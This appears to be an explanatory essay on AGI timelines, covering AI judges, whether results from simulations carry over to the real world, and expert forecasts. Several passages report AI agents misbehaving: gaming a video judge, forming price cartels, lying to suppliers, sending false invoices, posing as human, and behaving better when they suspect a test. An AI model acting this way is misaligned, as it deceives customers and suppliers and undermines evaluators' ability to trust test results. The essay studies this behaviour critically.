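Even in a perfect simulation, someone or something has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The SIMA team uses a Gemini model that watches the video, and its mistakes matter most when a skill is new. Suppose the judge passes 95% of successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge will pass about 9.5 successes and 9 failures, so nearly half of the attempts it passes are failures. If the agent succeeds in 60 of 100, the judge will pass 57 successes and only 4 failures.

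Random mistakes like these slow learning, but consistent ones can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. If the judge always passes an agent that hides a campfire's flames by standing in front of them, training will favour standing there over putting the fire out. The task setter, agent and judge were also all Gemini models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

The SIMA team defends its use of the judge by saying that they adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. Judging a task is also often easier than doing it, so a model that can't yet put out a campfire might reliably recognise one that has gone out.

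However, the agent's behaviour changes during training, and a judge whose ratings matched people's on the early attempts might not match them on the later ones. The same judge gave the rewards and scored the fixed list of ASKA tasks, so the scores may have risen partly because the agent learned to get high ratings without doing the tasks better. The shelter is better evidence, because a player can't build one without collecting the materials and using the right menus. The team could also ask people to rate the final videos, as it did for some tasks in other games.

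### How much breadth games provide

SIMA 2 can play many games, but the games have a lot in common. The SIMA team sorts their tasks into eight categories, which are interaction, navigation, using menus, using tools, construction, managing objects, gathering resources and combat. The team acknowledges that ASKA and Minecraft involve most of the same activities as the training games. Moving from one survival game to another is a smaller change than starting a new line of work. None of the categories covers comforting a friend, negotiating a lease or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the instructions.

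SIMA 2 shows a few signs of wider ability. With a person giving instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game it had never trained on. It worked out from on-screen text how to use a suction device that has no equivalent in its training games. SIMA 2 also keeps most of Gemini's language ability, so its breadth was never meant to come from games alone, and on this view games only have to add the ability to act.

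How much that addition matters depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, so better control of a game character would barely affect a system's rating on their scale. They do include the ability to learn new skills, and the self-improvement experiments are more relevant to that. But the agent in those experiments needed a separate round of training to learn anything new, whereas a person learns while playing.

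Google DeepMind is now looking for harder games. In August 2026, it described a growing collection of games for its agents, with tasks that "may one day transfer" to real problems (Google DeepMind, 2026). In May, Google had agreed to take a minority stake in the maker of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, form alliances and go to war. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* reports that Adrian Bolton of DeepMind said the game requires long-term planning and continual learning, skills that AI has not fully mastered. An alliance in EVE Online can spend months preparing for a war, and no world model can yet generate a world that lasts long enough for agents to practise planning on that scale.

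## Whether abilities shown in simulation carry over to the real world

SIMA 2 was trained and tested in software, and the tests included worlds generated by Genie 3. An AGI would have to work in the real world, where customers argue, parts wear out and mistakes cost money. The sim-to-real gap is engineers' term for the performance lost in moving from a simulator to its real counterpart.

### Where the gap comes from

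A simulator contains only the physics that its makers put in, and robots often fail because of something nobody thought to include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on a very high-friction carpet, after which the engineers bought a lot of carpets. It also describes some older Agility Robotics robots that shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position, a fault that no simulator would have included unless somebody already knew about it.

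Simulated people are also simpler than real ones. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed.

Simulations also have simpler goals. Researchers can score an agent running a simulated shop on its final bank balance, whereas a real manager also has to obey employment law and keep the staff from leaving. Mistakes in a simulation do almost no harm, so researchers can run an agent five times and report the average. If the agent triples its money in four runs and loses everything in the fifth, it ends with an average of 2.4 times what it started with. A real shopkeeper facing the same odds would get only one run, with a one in five chance of ruin.

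A simulation can also be harder than the job it represents. In Princeton University's CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models. This might mean the models are bad at business, or that the simulated market is unusually difficult.

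### Simulated and real shops

Shops offer the best-documented comparison, because the start-up Andon Labs has built both simulated and real ones. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent ordered stock by email, and GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula determined how much customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o supplied a normal price, the usual daily sales and a price elasticity (the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%). With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, charging 10% more cuts sales by 15%. The software then adjusted sales for the weather, the date and the variety on offer.

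Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a model outside simulation in 2025 by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the model's errors, and da Costa's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports how much money the shop lost.

| | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7, a newer model |
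| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Money | $500 became $2,218 on average, counting unsold stock | Lost $200 of $1,000 |
| Typical errors | Misjudging deliveries, forgetting orders | Giving discounts, selling below cost, inventing a payment account |
| Strangest episode | Declared the business closed, then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee | Claimed it would deliver goods in a blue blazer, then tried to email security staff |

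The simulation could not have revealed the real agent's tendency to grant discounts on request, because its sales came from a formula and no customer could ask for one. When a real customer questioned a discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of the customers, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The simulation did give some warning of the blazer episode, since in both the simulated and the real shop a long-running agent made further errors based on a false belief.

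The financial results from the simulation and the real shop are closer than they look. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models in the simulation ended with more cash than the original $500. The rest of the final value was stock, counted at its wholesale price. Sonnet beat the human baseline of $844, but that baseline came from one person who played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task. The real shop had unusually difficult customers, because Anthropic's staff immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

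Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, partly because the agent now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent was still easy to fool. It and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent in their office bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

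Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to write Vending-Bench 2, which adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 in the benchmark's simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The new version is more realistic because it includes problems that real shops had already exposed, so it may still leave out problems that haven't come up yet.

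Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying he didn't think humans could do much better at running Anthropic's vending machine. Petersson has a stake in the answer, but he also said that agents do worse as the business gets more complicated. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent an Andon agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't.

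A full-sized shop has gone less well. Since April 2026, an agent called Luna has managed Andon Market in San Francisco, where human employees do the physical work. After five months, the shop had just over $60,000 left of its $100,000 and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it had forgotten the relevant policy it had written.

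The loss is weaker evidence of how well Luna managed the shop than the forgotten policy is, because a good human manager might have lost money there too. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, so five months' rent is nearly twice the shop's revenue.

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models each invent and run five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*) and would have done better by leaving the money in the bank. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203. These results show that earning $8,000 in a simulated year is a poor guide to what a model will earn with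 a business of its own. They don't show that the models are worse than people at running a business, because most people would struggle to make a new one profitable in three days.

### Humanoid robots

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The scored attempts took place in unfamiliar scenes.

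GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, but its results varied widely between tasks. It got full marks for crossing a warehouse and did about as well at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If it succeeded in all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all nine together put five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them still broke it at least once.

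The same month, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This result and the 61% come from tests too different to show that reality is easier than simulation, or that Google DeepMind's model is better than OpenAI's. The 96% is for one kind of job, done by a model made for controlling robots, while the 61% is an average over ten jobs, done by a general-purpose language model that had to write code. Artificial Analysis also deliberately varied the room layouts and lighting, whereas factories work hard to keep a production line the same from day to day.

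Google DeepMind's previous robot model performed very differently on similar tasks. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with one type of hand scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. A single success rate for light bulbs would therefore depend on which task the company chose to report.

Performance on a real robot also depends on the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, and in all 10 once it could send several commands without stopping for another AI response. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do better when they supervise an already trained controller.

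A fair comparison would test the same model, with the same controls, in a simulated kitchen and then in a real copy of it. The simulation might overstate the model's ability because the simulator can wait while the model computes its next movement. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time, which is too slow for most real tasks. But the simulation could also understate the model's ability, since the contact between fingers and a slippery plate is hard to simulate accurately.

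Some developers avoid the physics problem by training on real robots. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. Robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way, much sooner than the test's inventor expected. However, the method requires people to collect hundreds of demonstrations, which is work that simulation was supposed to avoid.

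### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars, including Waymo, simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on the road. They can run new software on a recorded drive to see what the car would do now, or alter the scene so that a pedestrian steps out a second earlier. But the other drivers in a recording can't react to these changes. If the simulated car brakes sooner than the original did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, so the simulator also needs a realistic model of how people drive.

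Waymo has an unusually large amount of real driving to compare with its simulations. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

These are the company's own figures, but an outside group reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes that researchers judged serious enough for a police report. An important limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

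In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not appear in even an up-to-date crash rate. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing, even if they had never seen that closure before.

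Engineers can add the closure to a simulator now that they have seen it. Waymo's good safety record is strong evidence that its whole method works on ordinary city streets. But the company has also learned from hundreds of millions of real miles, so we can't tell from the record how much simulation contributed.

### When an agent suspects a test

An agent with the same abilities in both settings might still behave differently in a simulation because it treats the simulation as a game. People likewise try to bankrupt their relatives at Monopoly, even if they would never cheat a customer.

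Claude models have behaved ruthlessly in Andon Labs' simulated markets. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, thinks models now have a pretty good grasp of their situation. If so, these agents may have acted on the correct assumption that nobody would lose real money.

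But models have also behaved badly with real people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and one of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. According to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, in Andon's fifteen businesses Gemini 4 Neon twice posed as a human and advertised guaranteed 24-hour delivery of video greetings from Santa before it had hired any actors. These models may also have suspected they were in an experiment, since companies aren't usually started this way.

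A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models launched fewer unauthorised attacks in a cybersecurity test than Claude Mythos 5, but said more often that they were in a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising tests.

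An agent's conduct is harder to predict than its competence, because it may act differently if it suspects a test. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model the ability to load a dishwasher, so if it succeeds, it has that ability, at least under those conditions. It could also perform below its ability, and the test would then underestimate it. The arson in Emergence World, by contrast, could mean that the agents would burn down real buildings or only virtual ones.

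### What a simulation has to get right

For its results to transfer, a simulation has to reproduce whatever decides success or failure in the real task, but it doesn't have to look realistic. Pilots can practise engine failures in a flight simulator with crude scenery, as long as the controls and the aircraft respond correctly. A vending simulation could leave out the fridge, but it needs customers who haggle. A simulation of loading a dishwasher needs to model the friction between fingers and plates. To test an agent's conduct, a simulation also has to give it the same reasons to behave well or badly as it would have at work.

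The most convincing evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers could run several models in a simulation, publish the ranking they expect in reality, and then give the same models the real job with the same tools. They would need more than a few models. With three, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being right, so Andon's fifteen businesses could have done little to validate Vending-Bench even if the models had finished in the predicted order. With six, a random ranking has a one in 720 chance.

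A simulation should match both an agent's real-world scores and its real-world errors. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another simulated vending business, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. One agent might lose $200 by giving discounts and another by forgetting to restock. If a simulation predicted the loss correctly but got its cause wrong, the developer would try to fix the wrong fault.

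When an AI system is already doing a job, researchers can measure its work directly, as METR did when it estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Simulation is most useful before that point, when a mistake in the real job would be too damaging, but that is also when researchers have the least real-world performance to check the simulation against.

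## How far away researchers think it is

Simulations do not yet reliably predict how well an AI system will do a real job, so researchers mostly use other evidence to estimate how far away AGI is. They also disagree about what counts as AGI. Some say it is already here, and others say it is a few years away. Others think current systems lack something essential, or that AGI is a bad goal.

### The case that AGI has arrived

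Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, and people can then ask it for almost anything. Language and reasoning are more separate in people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. But Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between the two in these models, and the models can use other software for tasks they do badly. Morris and colleagues' objection, that a system has to be good at its tasks as well as broad, still applies.

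Brockman describes a more gradual arrival. In the spring of 2026, he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI", and R&D World (2026) reported that he considered himself 70 to 80% of the way to saying they had reached it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be GPT-6 Astra, the one before it or the one after. OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it never came. This describes gradual progress fairly, but the claim is hard to test because no single model's failure counts against it.

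His most specific reason is that Astra can use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Engineers used to write a separate connector for each program a model needed to use, and many programs offered no way to connect. A model that uses a computer as a person does can in principle operate all of them. This greatly widens the range of tasks it can attempt, though not necessarily the range it does well.

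In March 2026, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. One lucky app would be weak evidence of broad ability. When he repeated the claim in September, he gave no definition, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

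Forrester, a consultancy, published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, before it knew what Astra could do. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and it judges that Astra only just qualifies. Astra wrote its own tools to solve unfamiliar games, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended, and it does not adapt to a colleague over months. However, Forrester's lowest stage of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is a strange requirement for something general.

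### One system, five definitions

The table judges GPT-6 Astra by five definitions. The last column separates disputes about the word from disputes about the facts.

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra qualify? | What is left to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: can take on an open-ended range of requests | Yes, and so did the models of 2023 | The word: whether breadth is enough |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | The facts: nobody has compared it with workers across the economy |
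| ARC Prize: can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Shown only for small games | The facts: how efficiently it learns everything else |
| Legg's "minimal AGI": does the cognitive tasks that most people can do | Legg says it is too early to declare AGI | The facts: what weak points a long search would find |
| Hassabis: has every cognitive ability that humans have, including the highest creativity | No | The word: whether AGI should require so much |

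Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could agree about everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. More testing would help with the three definitions in between, but it would not resolve this disagreement. Legg describes the test he wants in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The system would first have to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its inner workings would then search for weak points, and it would qualify if they found none after months of trying. This would deal with the problem that testers can always have missed something, although people could still disagree about which tasks are "typical".

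The Charter's definition depends on values as well as facts. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, tells Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A study that weighted jobs by total pay would count a surgeon's hour much more than a carer's, while one that weighted them by hours worked would count the two hours equally. A model might meet the definition under one weighting but not the other, so researchers could at least report both results.

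### A few years off

Hassabis has shortened his estimate several times. In December 2025, he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he thought it was two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His expected range therefore moved from about 2030–2035 to about 2028–2029.

Tom's Guide reports that part of the reason is the progress of agents that carry out tasks with many steps. In April, Hassabis had said that AGI still needed continuous learning from new experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning. His forecast therefore depends on researchers solving these problems soon. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat that language with a little caution.

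In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compares Hassabis's spring estimate for AGI, "2030 plus or minus a year", with his remarks at Davos in January. Hassabis said there that an AGI would have to be able to invent a theory like general relativity, create a new genre of art, and control a body as well as elite athletes do. He thought current systems were "nowhere near" this. Marcus agrees with that definition and expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis could have changed his mind for good reasons, but the shorter estimate is remarkable if he still holds the same definition. In September, Google DeepMind still defined AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, so the company had not obviously lowered its standard.

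Legg avoids some of this ambiguity by giving separate forecasts for two levels. Minimal AGI can do what most people can do. Full AGI is also capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he was still comfortable with that estimate in September 2026. Inc. Russia reported that in late November he raised the chance that it arrives before 2028 to 65%, after a run of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

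Going from 50% to 65% nearly doubles the odds. If those results were Legg's reason, he must think they were almost twice as likely in a world where minimal AGI is that close as in one where it isn't. That link is not obvious, because minimal AGI doesn't require proving famous conjectures, which hardly anyone can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, suggests one in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence extends little beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

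### Something essential is missing

In May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, acknowledged that he would probably have called the models of the time AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he said they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026).

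**Learning from experience.** Brockman replies that it makes no difference whether a system stores what it learns inside the model or writes it in a notebook, as long as it adapts to its user. He tells Stratechery that note-taking has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games supports his view, since most of that success came from using its own notes. But notes suit some kinds of learning better than others. A pianist can write down which fingers to use in a difficult passage and still need weeks of practice to play it. SIMA 2 likewise improved at ASKA through further training. Researchers still need to find out how many jobs require this sort of practice, and how much of it a very capable model can do without.

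Goertzel made a similar complaint in September, telling Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself and lacked a creative spark. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In an account that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end and suggested a step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

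The general claim that AI can't produce breakthroughs is therefore out of date, but Hassabis's narrower point at Davos, that posing such a conjecture is harder than proving it, still stands. Two physics results from November are closer to what he wants. Inc. Russia reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and Astra developed a new mathematical approach to quantising gravity. It also reports that Nathaniel Craig used Astra to propose a way to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, a problem more than 50 years old. Physicists are still discussing the first result, and Craig says the second needs more research before anyone can use it. A physicist worked with Astra in both cases, so neither result shows what it would come up with alone.

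**Needing less data.** Two days after the Riemann announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, extended Bach's complaint about data to driving. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his comment that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas developers have billions of hours of data and still no "level-5" car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could.

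One person replied that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. That is true, and it narrows the gap considerably. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours, so a billion hours of driving data is about 10,000 times the teenager's experience instead of 50 million times, which is still a very large difference. Another person replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry passengers. Waymo's safety record on mapped city streets supports this, but LeCun's point was about driving anywhere.

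Before it released ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems managed to finish. It now says that frontier models, once they understand a game, generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Sceptics can therefore no longer say that models always learn a new task slowly, though they can still point to the enormous amount of training that comes first.

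In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), Marcus cited a Tufts University study as evidence that language models have lasting weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. The study tested two robot-control models on a puzzle that involves moving a stack of blocks. The better one succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and both failed every time with four. A hybrid system, which used a neural network to recognise patterns and a conventional program to plan, succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four. Marcus has recommended such hybrids for years, and thinks that language models alone are not a direct route to AGI.

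Astra's results make the broad version of this claim hard to defend. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote search algorithms and planners for each game, and for one game a program to check its predictions. Marcus could fairly call this a hybrid, since a neural network is using conventional programs to plan, and he could say the same of mathematical proofs that a program checks line by line. But no person had to design those programs for each game. Language models may be able to supply what Marcus correctly thought machines need, even though he doubted they could.

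Marcus also objects that success on benchmarks is the wrong kind of evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) replied to a *Nature* essay which held that AI already has human-level intelligence. They argued that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence in new situations, and that people who now say AGI has arrived have weakened the definition. Their argument already allowed for correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, so the autumn's proofs don't refute it. It is persuasive as a warning about narrow tests, but becomes less persuasive as models succeed in more unfamiliar situations.

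Marcus's bet with Brundage is more useful, because it commits each man to a prediction. Under the terms they set out, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. He gave odds of ten to one, which they say reflect his strong confidence. A developer may use about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work to adapt a system to a task, but may not build ten completely separate systems. None of the tasks involves robotics, so Brundage could win even if LeCun's objection about driving is right.

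Just after Astra's release, Marcus said in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had met any of the ten criteria. Within days he was saying that Astra met one or two of them, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Converting ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check now looks much more achievable. Alpöge's proof alone runs to 17 million lines of such code, which is probably more than people have ever written by hand, according to Understanding AI. But the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one enormous proof would not be enough.

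### Whether AGI is the right goal

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is a poor goal because human intelligence isn't general. In their view, people are good at what evolution required of them and can't see how bad they are at everything else. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only because other people are worse, and it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. A definition of AGI based on human abilities therefore isn't general, and no system with finite resources could meet a definition that covers every possible task.

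Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because only the first sets those limits aside. Researchers can still compare machines with people on the tasks people do, so the dispute is mostly about whether "general" is a good name for success at those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters a great deal when it defines the goal of a whole field.

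Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which has the advantage that a system wouldn't need to know everything in advance. But "anything humans can do" is as broad as the definitions they reject, and testers would still have to choose which skills to time. The paper also doesn't define what makes a task useful.

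They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. AlphaFold, which specialises in proteins, is good evidence for this. The Riemann proof is evidence against a strong version of the claim, because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write emails and run shops. Specialisation may be more efficient when the task is fixed and data are plentiful, while breadth helps when nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need.

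In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make the political objection that AGI is a vague term whose definitions suit the people trying to build it, and that promises of AGI attract public money, help justify limits on regulation and distract from social problems. They cite the governor of California, who proposed AI as an answer to traffic and homelessness. This criticism applies however capable the systems are, since even a very capable system could not build housing that voters had refused to allow. But Hanna and Bender also treated the idea that a program good at predicting words could do science autonomously as part of the myth. That part of their argument needs revising, because AI systems have since done a large part of the work on several major mathematical proofs.

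### Who gains from each answer

Huang's company sells the chips that developers use to train AI, and he promised in a September post that 400,000 more were coming. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

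Sceptics have interests too. LeCun works at AMI Labs on alternatives to today's language models, and the paper he co-wrote recommends research on such alternatives. Marcus, Hanna and Bender have written books criticising the industry. Forrester ends its announcement of AGI by inviting clients to book a guidance session. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they make surveys useful, because most respondents have less at stake in any one answer.

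### What surveys and forecasters say

The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their median answer gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116, as Wesney (2026) notes in *Futures of Intelligence*.

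Wesney attributes this gap of about 70 years to the choice of definition. But the two questions are nearly equivalent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that could do every task better or more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that the word "occupation" made them think of obstacles that "task" did not.

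The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about methods instead of dates in a survey published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't show that they thought AGI was far away, because they might have expected new approaches soon. It is also unclear whether a language model that reasons at length, takes notes and writes its own tools counts as a scaled-up version of the approaches they had in mind.

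Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer and more precise survey. In April and May 2026, it polled AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. A system would count as AGI if it was commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperformed 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Respondents forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

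The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates are easy to misread because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. Someone with the median expert's views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% between those years.

Forecasters seem to have recently been too cautious about things they can measure. The same panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Every group's median answer was between 3 and 4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Yudkowsky says that one week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The panel also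 answered before Astra's release, so its AGI dates may have changed since. But a forecast about every non-physical occupation depends partly on work that is hard to measure, and faster progress in software and mathematics might not carry over to that work.

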